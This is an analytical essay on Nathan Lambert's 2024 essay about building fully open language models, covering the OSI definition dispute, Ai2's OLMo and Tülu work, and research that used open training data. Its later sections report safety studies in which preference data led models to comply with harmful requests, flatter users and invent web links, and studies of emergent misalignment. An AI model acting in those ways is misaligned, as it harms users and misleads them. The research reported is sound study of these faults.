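# Nathan Lambert's Essay "Why I Build Open Language Models" (2024)

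## What does the essay say, and who is speaking?

*Why I build open language models* is a personal essay that Nathan Lambert, a machine learning researcher, published on 30 October 2024 in Interconnects, a newsletter he founded and runs. Lambert then worked at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. His job was to help train language models and give away everything that went into them. In the essay, he explains why he thought this work was worth doing, and he closes by asking other researchers to join in.

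A language model consists of weights, the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets customers use the model only through a product or a programming interface, as OpenAI does with GPT and Anthropic with Claude. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but the developer may keep the training data secret and attach conditions to the licence. Meta's Llama was the best-known example in 2024. The developer of a fully open model also releases the training data and code, and usually checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Ai2's OLMo models are fully open. Lambert calls such models "truly open", but he also uses "open-source AI" for both open-weight and fully open models, which makes some of his claims ambiguous.

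### The author

Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, which Lambert wrote when he left the institute in June 2026, describes his indirect route to language models. He studied electrical engineering and arrived at the University of California, Berkeley in August 2017 for a PhD on microscopic mechanical devices. Once there, he decided he should be working on AI. Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel, two prominent AI professors, declined to supervise him, and he eventually found an adviser among Levine's postdoctoral researchers. In May 2022 he joined Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts openly released models. After ChatGPT came out, he wrote a blog post on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that rewards a model for answers people prefer. The post went viral, and Hugging Face had him form a team to work on RLHF.

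Lambert moved to Ai2 in October 2023, having met the Ai2 researcher Luca Soldaini at a conference in Hawaii. He worked there on post-training, the later training stage that turns a base model, which only predicts text, into a useful assistant. In his first year he made RewardBench, a benchmark for the models that score answers during RLHF. He played a small part in the first OLMo release, in February 2024, and recalls that he "squeaked onto the papers" by being helpful and doing some basic post-training. But in an Interconnects post on the day of the release, he called the fully open OLMo line of work probably the main reason he had joined. He therefore wrote the essay as a participant with a stake in the outcome, one year into the job.

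### The dispute over "open source"

Meta was the largest presence in open AI that autumn. In July it had released Llama 3.1 in three sizes, the biggest with 405 billion parameters (individual weights). In Interconnects' *Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's AI strategy, and the new, open frontier model ecosystem*, Lambert judged the suite best in class among open-weight models and put the biggest model in the same range as Claude 3 and GPT-4o. The first OLMo models had 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

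Meta also promoted Llama as open source, a term that had a settled meaning for software but not yet for AI. The Open Source Initiative (2024), the nonprofit that maintains the software definition, tried to supply one for AI by releasing version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition on 28 October, two days before Lambert's essay. Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024) listed the four freedoms that the definition carries over from software: anyone may use the system for any purpose, study how it works, modify it, and share it. The Initiative compromised on training data, requiring developers to describe it well enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, but not to share the data itself.

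Llama fails to meet the OSI's definition on two counts, as SiliconANGLE's *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024) explained. Its licence restricts commercial use by applications with more than 700 million users, and Meta discloses neither the training data nor a full description of it. Meta immediately rejected the definition, arguing that no single definition of open-source AI exists. Some in the open-source world were unhappy for other reasons. Brockmeier's *OSI board AMA at All Things Open* (2024) called the definition "somewhat controversial" and reported that the board spent much of a public question session defending it. Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, largely agreed with the definition as a step in the right direction, according to Data Phoenix (2024).

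In 2023, Lambert repeated Meta's "open-source" label for Llama 2 until Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI corrected him, as he recounts in Interconnects' *The koan of an open-source LLM*, from March 2024. That August, he examined a late draft of the definition in Interconnects' *On the current definition of open-source AI*. He found the data compromise reasonable because copyright and privacy law make it risky to redistribute web text, and only part of Dolma, the dataset behind OLMo, was totally clear of such questions. He expected the definition to matter mainly to lawmakers, who could use it to exempt open-source systems from parts of a bill, and hardly at all to developers, who would keep using Llama whatever its label.

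A developer could therefore meet the Initiative's standard with good documentation and no dataset, which falls short of what Lambert means by "truly open". He does not mention that version 1.0 had just appeared. He writes instead of "current efforts" and complains that they show "too much agreement", since open-source software developed through long disputes in the 1990s. His one firm demand is that the eventual definition "needs to work without Meta", which has restrictive licences and might stop releasing models at any time. In March, by contrast, he had warned that a definition Meta disliked would spread slowly, and that without rich companies like Meta the open ecosystem might be impossible to pay for, a problem he does not address in the October essay.

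### The case for openness

Lambert opens the essay by complaining that most arguments from his own side, the advocates of open-source AI, feel like "damage control". He does not say which arguments he means, and he moves straight to Meta, whose commercial reasons for releasing Llama had come to dominate the discussion. The complaint is clearer in his March post, where he urged advocates to stop debating the marginal risks of openness (the harm a released model adds to what closed models and existing tools already make possible) and start describing its marginal benefits. The October essay reads as a first attempt at that description.

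Lambert opens by briefly claiming that openness is "obviously good" for reducing the concentration of power, makes systems more robust, and serves education and research. For robustness he cites the XZ backdoor, a hidden security hole discovered in 2024 in a widely used open-source package. The example both supports and weakens his claim, because it involves an attack on an open project as well as its discovery. He thinks people outside Meta who care about open AI are mostly motivated by fear of repeating social networks and recommender systems, where negligent companies did more damage than malicious ones. Against that fear he sets an optimistic picture, taking *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei about the good that AI might do, as the baseline for what a world with more open AI could look like.

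Lambert then gives a bulleted list of six benefits. He does not sort them by how much openness each one needs, though this matters to his thesis because he argues for fully open models and against settling for partly open ones.

| Benefit | Support Lambert offers | Would open weights be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| More secure software | A contrast between the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when one company's faulty update crashed computers worldwide, and the broad monitoring of open code | Only in part; outsiders also need the code |
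| More stakeholders in AI's development | His own work with researchers in social choice, the theory of how groups combine their members' preferences | Only in part; much of the development happens before the weights exist |
| More people able to use AI | None | Yes |
| Data stays with the organisation that owns it | None | Yes; the organisation runs the model on its own machines |
| Profits go to product builders instead of large platforms | A remark that a diverse economy is more robust and "distinctly American" | Yes, if the licence allows commercial use |
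| Regulators can examine systems directly | A contrast with access that companies arrange for them | For testing a model, yes; for tracing why it behaves as it does, no |

So three of the six would follow from Llama about as well as from OLMo. The case for releasing data and code rests on the other three and the earlier claim about education and research. Lambert argues for some of these in a sentence and asserts the rest. He partly admits this near the start, where he says the reasoning for open models "feels innate" to his work.

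His least familiar claim is that openness "de-escalates culture", because everyone can see the decisions behind a model and adjust to them. He argues that the values of the people who build a technology matter more with AI, since earlier technologies carried messages between people, whereas many users have something like a relationship with an AI model. He contrasts openness with the position of Anthropic, whose culture, he says, helped it make Claude intriguing but also exposes the company to cultural disputes. He gives no case in which publishing the decisions behind a model calmed a dispute, and his own August post suggests the opposite can happen. In that post he predicted that open developers would take the legal and cultural blame for the whole industry's use of web data, since they would eventually be the only ones saying plainly what they had used.

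Lambert makes several concessions. He expects a flourishing open ecosystem to still contain many kinds of closed models, and he calls openness "a spectrum". He also accepts that seeing how a model was made does not give people control over it. Control is "not democratized", he writes, because few organisations can afford to take part. His boldest claim is that many of the risks experts had expected from open models have been "disproven". In a footnote to that sentence, he grants that image generation carries clear risks, says he is glad not to be working on it, and suggests that narrow regulation is probably necessary.

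### "White rice research" and the appeal to researchers

In the second half, Lambert writes from experience about the work itself. He calls his job "white rice research", presumably for the plain staple that other people build meals on. Ai2 releases solid models that may not quite beat Llama, documents every step and maintains large data repositories. He finds the documentation boring and most of his work not particularly novel, but he thinks it lets new research groups pick up ideas that Ai2 had no time to finish. He therefore sees the OLMo models more as "research infrastructure" than as products. He still held that view in his 2026 farewell post, which uses the same phrase and describes the pleasure of visiting a university where many graduate students were building on OLMo.

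If OLMo is infrastructure, a lower benchmark score than Llama's counts against it only when the gap is so wide that findings about OLMo no longer apply to the models people use. Lambert was aware of the gap. He reports that Ai2 could easily use ten times its computing power, that websites were closing their archives to AI training, and that open work on RLHF had been "up to years behind" the closed laboratories. He also gives what he calls a more opinionated view, that Ai2 is what OpenAI originally seemed set to become.

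He then turns to recruitment, the most fully argued part of the essay. He argues that large technology companies have committed so much money that their models will get close to the best achievable result whoever works for them, so one more researcher changes little there. A new researcher would make much more difference at Ai2, where a handful of people drive most of the progress on OLMo. Timing also matters, because regulation or market dominance could shut open models out before they mature, even if the world would be better off with them. He says experienced people who want the field to stay scientific should join now rather than wait for their stock options to vest.

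If Lambert's facts are right, his reasoning is sound as career advice, because it shows that a researcher makes more difference to open models than to closed ones. Whether that difference is good depends on the benefits described in the first half of the essay, where the argument is thinnest. One of the facts is also questionable. Lambert says that no other group offers this kind of work as its "number one priority", but in August he had named EleutherAI's Pythia and the LLM360 project alongside OLMo as models whose makers document everything.

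### An informal text and its reception

The essay is a personal reflection rather than a position paper. Lambert published it on his thirtieth birthday, which was also his first anniversary at Ai2, and he introduces it as a rare indulgence in writing about himself. It appeared in a newsletter owned by his own company, with a voiceover he says he had fun recording. The only reviewer he thanks is Soldaini, the colleague who had told him Ai2 was hiring. Lambert often writes "we" when he means Ai2, but he does not claim to speak for the institute. He also uses the essay to recruit for Ai2, or at least for places like it.

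The essay drew little public response. No full-length reply seems to have appeared, but two readers left substantial comments beneath it. One, an employee of the AI company Together who had earlier worked at Google and Meta, took a kinder view of Meta's role than Lambert did. The other had used OLMo checkpoints in research and agreed that the benefits of openness outweighed the risks, but objected to the word "disproven".

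### Safety, then and in 2026

Lambert names OLMo and Molmo, Ai2's first model to handle images as well as text, but doesn't mention Tülu, the family of open post-training recipes that was his main project. He had spent the summer recruiting colleagues for Tülu 3, which Ai2 released the month after the essay, and his closing promise of "new stuff to share very soon" may refer to it.

A more consequential gap is safety. The essay never uses the word, and Lambert does not argue that open models help anyone study or reduce the dangers of AI. He had already set out such an argument in Interconnects' *We disagree on what open-source AI should mean*, from spring 2024. There he divided the supporters of open AI into four groups: accelerationists and capitalists; scientists; people worried about inclusion and concentrated power; and advocates of freedom. He put Meta in the first group and himself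 and Ai2 among the scientists. As he described it, the scientists argue that closed laboratories will study the risks they themselves are exposed to, while many outside researchers with full access can find risks nobody has thought of.

Two years later, safety had moved to the top of Lambert's reasons. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), the slides for his guest lecture at Harvard on 22 October 2026, reuses the essay's title as a heading for four reasons. The first is that AI needs more openness to foster safety and long-term innovation. The second is a worry that the United States is losing its hold on the scientific ecosystem by being closed, which appears in the essay only in the phrase about a "distinctly American" economy. The third, a personal one, is that open models offered Lambert a distinctive career when he was not an AI insider. The last is that sharing the benefits of AI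 widely "feels right".

The lecture belonged to a course on AI safety, which may partly explain the new order. The change also doesn't prove that Lambert's motives had shifted. In the farewell post, he said that concentration of power and a narrow approach to studying the safety of the most advanced models had driven him for three or four years, a period that began before the essay. On the slide just before the four reasons, he again lists himself under scientific progress and understanding, and adds in brackets that these help long-term innovation and safety. His safety claim therefore depends on his claim about science, because open models make AI safer only if researchers learn things from them that they could not learn from closed or open-weight models.

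## Does full openness help research and AI safety?

Ai2 says researchers have already learned such things from its models. Its official statement *Who gets to understand AI?* (July 2026) lists four outside studies that used Olmo and says that in all of them "a fully open model was essential". This is true of some of the studies but false of at least one.

### The institute's case and Lambert's

Ai2 was making this argument before Lambert wrote the essay. Its first OLMo paper, *OLMo: Accelerating the Science of Language Models*, argued in early 2024 that companies had closed off the most powerful models just as scientists needed details of their data and training to study their biases and risks. Lambert echoes the subtitle when he writes that Ai2 wants to accelerate the science so that academics and regulators can keep pace with the companies selling AI. The 2026 statement keeps the scientific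 argument and adds a national one, that American researchers increasingly depend on capable open models developed abroad.

The institute is more careful than Lambert about what each degree of openness achieves. It says open-weight models give organisations more choice, make them less dependent on any one provider and lower the cost of new applications, which covers roughly half of Lambert's list of benefits. But it says researchers need the data, code and checkpoints to reproduce results, investigate a model's behaviour and assess claims about its safety. The Stanford computer scientist James Landay makes the same distinction in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough*, where he says open weights let people find out whether they can run a model, while full openness lets them find out whether they can trust and improve it.

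Both Ai2 texts say that researchers need openness to study a model's risks or safety, an argument the essay leaves out. Only Lambert argues that openness calms cultural disputes, that Meta is a poor representative of open AI, and that research had disproved many of the feared risks.

### What Ai2 gives away

With the first OLMo, Ai2 released the weights of four 7-billion-parameter variants and one 1-billion-parameter model, hundreds of checkpoints, the training code and logs, and its evaluation tools. It also released Dolma, a dataset of 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from 5 billion documents. Anyone could reconstruct the exact order of a model's training data. Ai2 licensed the code and weights under Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use and modification. In a May 2025 passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Lambert counted OLMo among the permissively licensed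 models, admitting his bias, and said that a company's IT department could reject Llama and Google's Gemma because of their restrictive terms.

*Olmo 3* (2025) documents three stages of base training, followed by separate branches for a reasoning model (Think), an ordinary assistant (Instruct) and a model trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The post-training data, called Dolci, is also public.

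Tülu 3, which Lambert led, has a fully open recipe, but the models made with it are not fully open. He recalls in his Interconnects farewell post that the team set out to beat Meta's post-training of Llama 3, starting from Meta's own base model. Ai2 could publish its recipe on any terms it liked, but the finished weights are modified Llama weights, so Meta's licence conditions still apply to them. Researchers can study how Ai2's post-training changed Llama, but they cannot inspect Llama's pretraining data.

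### What weights cannot tell a researcher

A commenter on the Interconnects essay argued that once Llama is available, adding OLMo makes little difference to bad actors but an enormous difference to researchers. How much it helps researchers depends on what they want to know. With the weights alone, they can run a model, train it further, and read or alter its activations, the numbers that pass through its layers as it runs. To find out what the model was trained on, they need the training data. To find out when a behavior appeared, they need checkpoints saved during training. To prove that certain data caused the behavior, they usually have to remove that data and train the model again, which also requires the code.

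Some of the studies that Ai2 cites needed full openness, while others needed only open weights. Ai2 does not name the studies, but its example of clinical bias apparently comes from *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, by Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025). They had OLMo write descriptions of imaginary patients and found that 98% of those with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, were women, against about 64% of real patients in the United States. They then took the activations that the word "Male" produced in one prompt and inserted them into another. When they amplified these activations at least twofold, every patient described was a man. They chose OLMo over GPT-4 because they needed access to the model's internals. Llama would also have given them that access, so full openness was convenient but not essential.

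The study of knowledge cutoffs, probably *Dated Data* (2024), depended only partly on open training data. Its test compares the knowledge cutoff a developer reports with the one the model's behaviour implies, and was designed to work without the training data. But the study needed public datasets to explain the mismatches. It found that deduplication had not worked as intended and that web crawls contained material older than their dates suggested.

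Ai2's claim holds better for drug names. *What's in a Name?* (2026), which matches Ai2's description of the fourth study, counted how often each drug appeared in Olmo 3's training corpus and found that some never did. If the model answers correctly about one of those drugs, it must be using the name, since related drugs often have names with the same ending. Researchers with only the model's weights could not rule out that it had memorized the answer. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) similarly confirmed that all the medical reviews in its tests were in OLMo's pretraining data, so OLMo did not give outdated answers simply because the reviews were missing from that data.

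### Paraphrased test questions in Olmo 3's data

Developers measure progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. A score means little if the model was trained on the questions, so developers filter out training text that repeats them word for word. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, the remaining study on Ai2's list, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for training text that poses the same problems in different words.

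The researchers converted a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text, into embeddings. These are lists of numbers that lie close together when two texts are similar. For each benchmark question, they retrieved the closest matches, and Google's Gemini judged whether learning to solve the training item would be enough to solve the test question. On 190 pairs the researchers had labelled by hand, Gemini accepted at most 5.5% of non-matches but missed up to 30% of some kinds of true match, so the counts are probably too low.

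Every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python programs, had at least one equivalent in the data, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. Together, the standard filters the researchers tried removed 11% of the CodeForces matches and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. The researchers also found that Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Ai2 reports its scores. Ai2 has since corrected this mistake.

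To measure how training on benchmark data affects scores, researchers split three benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 7B on exact or reworded copies of one half, and tested it on both halves.

| Benchmark | Accuracy before | After exact copies (practised half / other half) | After reworded copies (practised half / other half) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 66.0% | 87.9% / 87.3% | 85.8% / 86.2% |
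| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9% | 48.4% / 43.4% | 39.2% / 36.2% |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 46.4% | 63.0% / 48.8% | 55.1% / 53.6% |

On MuSR, practice on half the questions raised accuracy on the other half by about 20 points. Accuracy on a separate benchmark of detective puzzles did not change, which suggests that Olmo had learned to handle MuSR questions without getting better at reasoning. That comparison is weak because Olmo started barely above chance on the detective puzzles. By contrast, practice on reworded MBPP problems raised accuracy on a different programming benchmark from 55% to 67%, which looks like real learning.

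Real training data contains far fewer such copies. From the MBPP matches, Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that each test question has about four equivalents per 10,000 training examples, then trained models on a mixture with that rate. On MuSR questions with no equivalent in the mixture, Olmo 3 scored 11.4 points higher than a copy trained on clean data. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models gained 9.9 and 11.4 points. The Olmo figure is the least reliable because no gap had appeared halfway through training, and part of the final gap came from the clean copy getting worse.

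The first half of the study counted how many reworded questions were in a model's training data, which nobody outside Alibaba can do for Qwen. The second half measured how far such questions inflate a score, and for that Qwen's open weights were enough. The realistic rate used in the Qwen runs still had to come from Olmo's data.

The study also shows how openness can put a developer at a disadvantage. Researchers could find the contamination in Olmo because Ai2 had published its data, while companies with the same problem can hide it. Spiesberger and colleagues warn that treating Olmo as unusually contaminated would be unfair and would create "a perverse incentive against transparency".

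### Tracing unsafe behaviour to its source

The clearest safety example began with a fault in OLMo 2. Ai2 trained the model first to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then to favour whichever of two answers to the same prompt was labelled better (preference training). In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri of Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, compared the checkpoints from before and after preference training. The earlier checkpoint refused harmful requests, but the later one often complied if the request came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

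They measured how the model's activations differed between complying and refusing, then searched 378,000 preference pairs for the same difference between the better-labelled answer and the other. In the pairs that matched most closely, the label favoured an answer that complied with a harmful request over one that refused. To test whether these pairs were the cause, they changed the data and repeated the preference training from the earlier checkpoint:

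- Removing the 30,000 closest matches cut the harmful behaviour by 63%, with no loss on their tests of general performance.
- Swapping the labels on those pairs cut it by 78%, with a small loss in mathematics.
- Dropping the answers written by the worst four of the 20 models that had generated the data cut it by 84%.

With only the final weights, they would have seen that the model sometimes complied, but they could not have shown that preference training was responsible or fixed the fault at its source. Findings like this support Lambert's safety argument.

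Other Goodfire researchers then tried to predict such faults before training. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal concepts to describe the answers in Dolci's roughly 260,000 preference pairs, and recorded which concepts appeared more often in the favoured answers. Their forecasts of how training would change the model closely matched what happened, with an R² of 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. Forecasts for particular kinds of prompt had an R² of 0.58. They tested both on prompts from Dolci, so it is unclear how well the method works on unfamiliar ones.

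They found that Dolci also weakened a model's refusals, and taught it to flatter users who asked nonsensical physics questions and to offer made-up web links. Goodfire was able to repair the refusals, but its *Predictive Data Debugging* reports that its methods only partly fixed the links and the flattery. That summary also promotes the company's commercial software. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* supports the main finding with different evidence. In Olmo 3 7B, values relevant to safety grew stronger during supervised fine-tuning and weaker during preference training.

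Ai2 (2026) presents the Goodfire project as a success for Olmo's fully open pipeline, but the project's main experiments trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci. They needed open post-training data, but the base model only had to be open-weight. Tülu 3 also combines open post-training data with an open-weight base model, so a recipe built on someone else's model can still support safety research if the question is about post-training.

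Tracing behaviour to data does not always work. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee trained Olmo 3 7B on about 25,000 Dolci examples and picked seven habits that emerged, including bold formatting and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each habit, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples that various methods identified as its source, then trained again. This generally worked no better than removing examples at random. Refusal was the one clear exception, which fits the Goodfire results.

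The methods can work, since the best of them eliminated a fault that Rosser and Lee had planted. Training on coding problems alone also brought out most of the habits. Rosser and Lee suspect that Olmo had already picked up the character of a chatbot earlier in training, and that almost any later training brought it out. The result is tentative because their setup was a small-scale imitation of Ai2's. The experiment still depended on full openness, because they needed both the data and a checkpoint from the middle of training.

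### A dispute that open weights could start but not settle

The Tülu 3 team coined the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training that rewards a model when a program can confirm its answer, as in mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues, including Lambert, replaced the correct rewards with random ones. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 29.1 points from correct rewards. Random rewards often failed to improve Llama 3 and OLMo 2. Researchers who tested new training methods only on Qwen could therefore have credited a method with gains that random rewards would also have produced.

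This experiment needed only the weights of models from several families, but its result is harder to explain. Shao and colleagues argue that the training algorithm amplifies habits a model already has, in this case reasoning by writing code. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this line of research, sets out two rival explanations and calls the question open. One is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The other explanation is that stronger models gain for reasons unrelated to the algorithm's bias. If Alibaba published Qwen's training data, researchers could at least look for the test problems in it, as Spiesberger and colleagues did with Olmo.

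### Small models and the frontier

The main objection to all this work is that Olmo is far smaller and weaker than the models people worry about. The largest Olmo 3 has 32 billion parameters. Size can matter in emergent misalignment, where a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, sometimes starts behaving badly in unrelated situations. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found the effect consistently in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Across the models, severity rose with size (a correlation of 0.67). A lab that tested only Olmo-sized models might conclude that the danger was rare.

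*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) produced emergent misalignment in Olmo 3.1 32B and used that model to challenge earlier work suggesting that misaligned models share an internal direction, which researchers could remove to make them safer. When the researchers identified the direction in a copy of Olmo trained on insecure code and removed it from a copy trained on bad medical advice, the second copy became more misaligned. One counterexample is enough to refute a claim that the direction is universal, even if it comes from a mid-sized model. But Olmo is a poor guide to how often a frontier model will misbehave.

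The gap extends to technique. Lambert conceded in the 2024 essay that open RLHF lagged and that the best open preference dataset was more than a year old. In June 2026, in the Interconnects farewell post, he wrote that fully open post-training recipes were "about as far behind as they ever have been" and falling further back. He blamed how quickly other laboratories were exploiting new methods, including training models to carry out long tasks as agents. So researchers can learn from Olmo how preference data erodes refusals, but they may learn little from it about faults that arise from training methods Ai2 has never used.

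Part of the lag follows from how Lambert works. The essay describes his approach as finding an obvious gap and filling it in public. He built the RewardBench benchmark because nothing like it existed. When he saw that companies did RLHF differently from academics, he planned to "do what the closed labs are doing and share it", and someone who works this way will usually be behind.

Turing Post reports that Lambert does not believe open models will ever catch up with closed ones, but expects them to be the "engine" of the next ten years of AI research. In his farewell post, he argues that open research trains the next generation of scientists, gives people the language they use to understand AI, and leaves room for long-shot ideas. He also says Ai2 could never answer all the interesting questions about its own models, so outsiders need the recipes.

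The argument that full openness helps AI safety is stronger for methods than for findings. Goodfire's finding about OLMo 2 concerns one dataset that no frontier company uses unmodified, but any company could use the same method to search its own preference data. Outsiders could check the result only if the company published that data.

The history of verifiable rewards shows a strength and a weakness in Lambert's case. Ai2 named the method in late 2024 as part of an open project, and researchers have since used open models to expose one of its pitfalls. But Lambert admits that Ai2 was "too slow to react" when companies began building reasoning models with similar techniques.

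## Do open models reduce the concentration of power?

Lambert calls open-source AI "obviously good for reducing the concentration of power" without giving an argument, but his list of benefits suggests one. When anyone can download a good model, any company with enough hardware can host it for customers, so hosts have to compete on price. The price should fall towards the cost of the computing, leaving most of the profit to whoever builds useful products on top of the model. A customer who dislikes one host can take the same weights to another, or run them in-house, so no host can dictate terms.

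Similar reasoning explains why a large company would give a model away. In the Interconnects essay, Lambert says Meta does it to "commoditize their complements". Complements are products that people use together, such as cars and petrol, and cheap petrol is good for carmakers. Meta earns its money mainly from advertising on its social networks and builds language models into them, so it gains when models are cheap. OpenAI loses because it sells access to models. Lambert calls this the right strategy for Meta, and his *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (2026) still recommends Mark Zuckerberg's July 2024 letter on the subject. But he also thinks that Meta is largely preserving its own concentration of power by weakening its competitors.

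Free weights also help people who use models more than people who want to make them. A hospital with a model's weights can keep patient records on its own machines and adapt the model to its needs, but it has no say in what goes into the next version or whether there is one. Lambert concedes this when he says few organisations can afford to take part. His claim is therefore stronger for using models, where any open-weight model will do, than for making them, even though Ai2's published recipes ought to help with that.

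### A kinder view of Meta

A Together employee who commented on the Interconnects post, apparently Yaroslav Bulatov to judge by a linked blog, thought Lambert was too hard on Meta. The commenter argued that Meta needs a good language model for its own products anyway and loses nothing by releasing it. In this view, companies keep secret whatever they sell. Google sells computing and hides its hardware designs, OpenAI sells access to its weights and hides those, and Meta sells neither but would never share its record of who knows whom. The commenter added that Meta's engineers also push for openness, because they typically stay less than two years and want to keep using their work after they leave.

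According to the comment, none of this makes Meta a rival of Ai2. Ai2, as a nonprofit, draws on different funds, and a partly open model should make it easier to build a fully open one, much as a carmaker would benefit from taking apart a finished prototype.

Tülu 3 largely supports the idea that Llama can serve as a prototype. Ai2 started from Llama 3's base model, so it could develop a modern post-training recipe without paying to train a base model of that quality. It then applied much the same recipe to OLMo 2, which is fully open. However, the Tülu 3 models built on Llama still carry Meta's licence.

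The argument about competition is weaker. Meta and Ai2 may not apply for the same grants, but they hire from the same small pool of people, which Lambert tries to recruit from in his essay. Lambert's *Open-source AI without Jensen* (2026) quotes Dylan Patel, the head of the research firm SemiAnalysis, on why nobody in the United States had spent a few billion dollars on an open model better than the Chinese ones. Patel said "It's not money, it's talent", and named Meta as one of four companies where most of the best people work.

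### From Llama 4 to Muse Spark Open

The essay warned that Meta might stop releasing models, and in less than a year the warning looked prescient. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and then put out few open models. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert ranked the leading laboratories as of July 2026 and marked the Chinese entries from Moonshot AI and Zhipu as open-weight, but not Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. The timeline of key open-weight models in his Harvard lecture leaves out Llama 4. Of the ten models it lists from January 2025 to August 2026, nine are Chinese and the other is OpenAI's gpt-oss.

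On 15 October 2026, Meta released Muse Spark Open, its first large open model since Llama 4 a year and a half earlier. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) treats the release as a change of direction. The model has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion at a time. According to *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (AiSeek, 2026), it was Meta's second open-weight Muse model, after the much smaller Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters. So Meta never gave up on open weights entirely.

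Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that three days before that release, Meta launched Muse Wonder, which it says is more capable and which it intends to keep proprietary. The comment under the essay offers a good explanation. If companies share what they do not sell, Meta had a reason to give Llama away in 2024. It has since begun offering Muse models to developers through its own API, which gives it a reason to keep its best model proprietary.

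The licence also suggests that Meta is not interested only in making models cheap. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta describes "limited commercial terms" that let many developers use the model for free. Other developers presumably have to pay, though Meta does not say there who they are. Any fee on the more successful businesses would take back some of the profit that Lambert hoped would go to product builders.

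Still, the release gives users real independence. Seven companies offered to host the model from the first day. Meta says it fits on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each, which is expensive for a person but an ordinary purchase for a business. A business that runs the model this way doesn't share its data with any supplier, and Meta cannot switch off that copy.

### Qwen at the centre

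By the time Meta returned, most developers had moved to Chinese models. The best evidence comes from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracked about 1,500 open language models, mostly through the Hugging Face website. Lambert is hardly a neutral observer. The report grew out of his ATOM Project, a campaign for truly open American models, and he and Florian Brand say they want it to inspire investment, so a large Chinese lead helps their case.

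| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative downloads | US 177 million, China 97 million (March 2025) | China 1.15 billion, US 723 million (March 2026) |
| Share of new derivatives (models made by further training someone else's) | Meta 44% (August 2024, its peak) | Alibaba's Qwen 69%, Meta 11% (February 2026) |
| Share of open-model text processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access | Meta 37.4% (January 2025) | DeepSeek 31.1%, Xiaomi 27.2%, Meta zero (January 2026) |

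Some of these figures are less reliable than they look. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files as a download, so automated software tests inflate the totals, especially for small models. Downloads can also understate use, because a company can download a model once and serve millions of people with it. The OpenRouter figures cover only the ten most used open models each month. The 69% comes from the single month in which Alibaba released Qwen3.5. Lambert and Brand put Qwen's normal share of derivatives since May 2025 at 40% or more, with Meta and Google holding about 10% each. Still, they find the same broad trend in every source they checked, and only a very large error would reverse it.

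People who build on other people's models are increasingly concentrating on Qwen. Its usual share roughly matches Meta's at its peak, and in February 2026 it was far higher. Qwen accounts for about four fifths of all Chinese downloads and nearly half of the worldwide total. Much of this comes from small models. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as everything from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three Chinese companies combined.

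The evidence is more mixed for large models. On OpenRouter, DeepSeek and Xiaomi were almost level in January 2026, and both had smaller shares than Meta had held a year before. Lambert and Brand also compared each model's downloads with a target for its size and age. Two large American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, reached 17 to 20 times their targets, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell well short. A developer who wants a large open model therefore has several serious suppliers in two countries, which was not true when Lambert wrote the essay.

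Alibaba's position is also weaker than that of a closed provider with the same share. It cannot raise the price of a Qwen model that someone has already downloaded, or see how they use it. But it chooses the training data, which it keeps secret, and those choices affect everyone who builds on Qwen. It also decides whether to release another open Qwen, so developers who switched from Meta's models now depend on Alibaba's strategy instead.

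That strategy may be no more permanent. Lambert argues in Interconnects that most Chinese laboratories, like OpenAI and Anthropic, mainly want to build the best model they can. He says they first released weights because they needed adoption, attention and feedback, especially from the San Francisco Bay Area. Alibaba had long reserved its largest models for its cloud customers. In July 2026, however, Xi Jinping publicly committed China's AI industry to open source, and days later Alibaba announced that it would release the weights of the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8. State support makes the supply of open models look steadier, but it also ties that supply to one government's policy.

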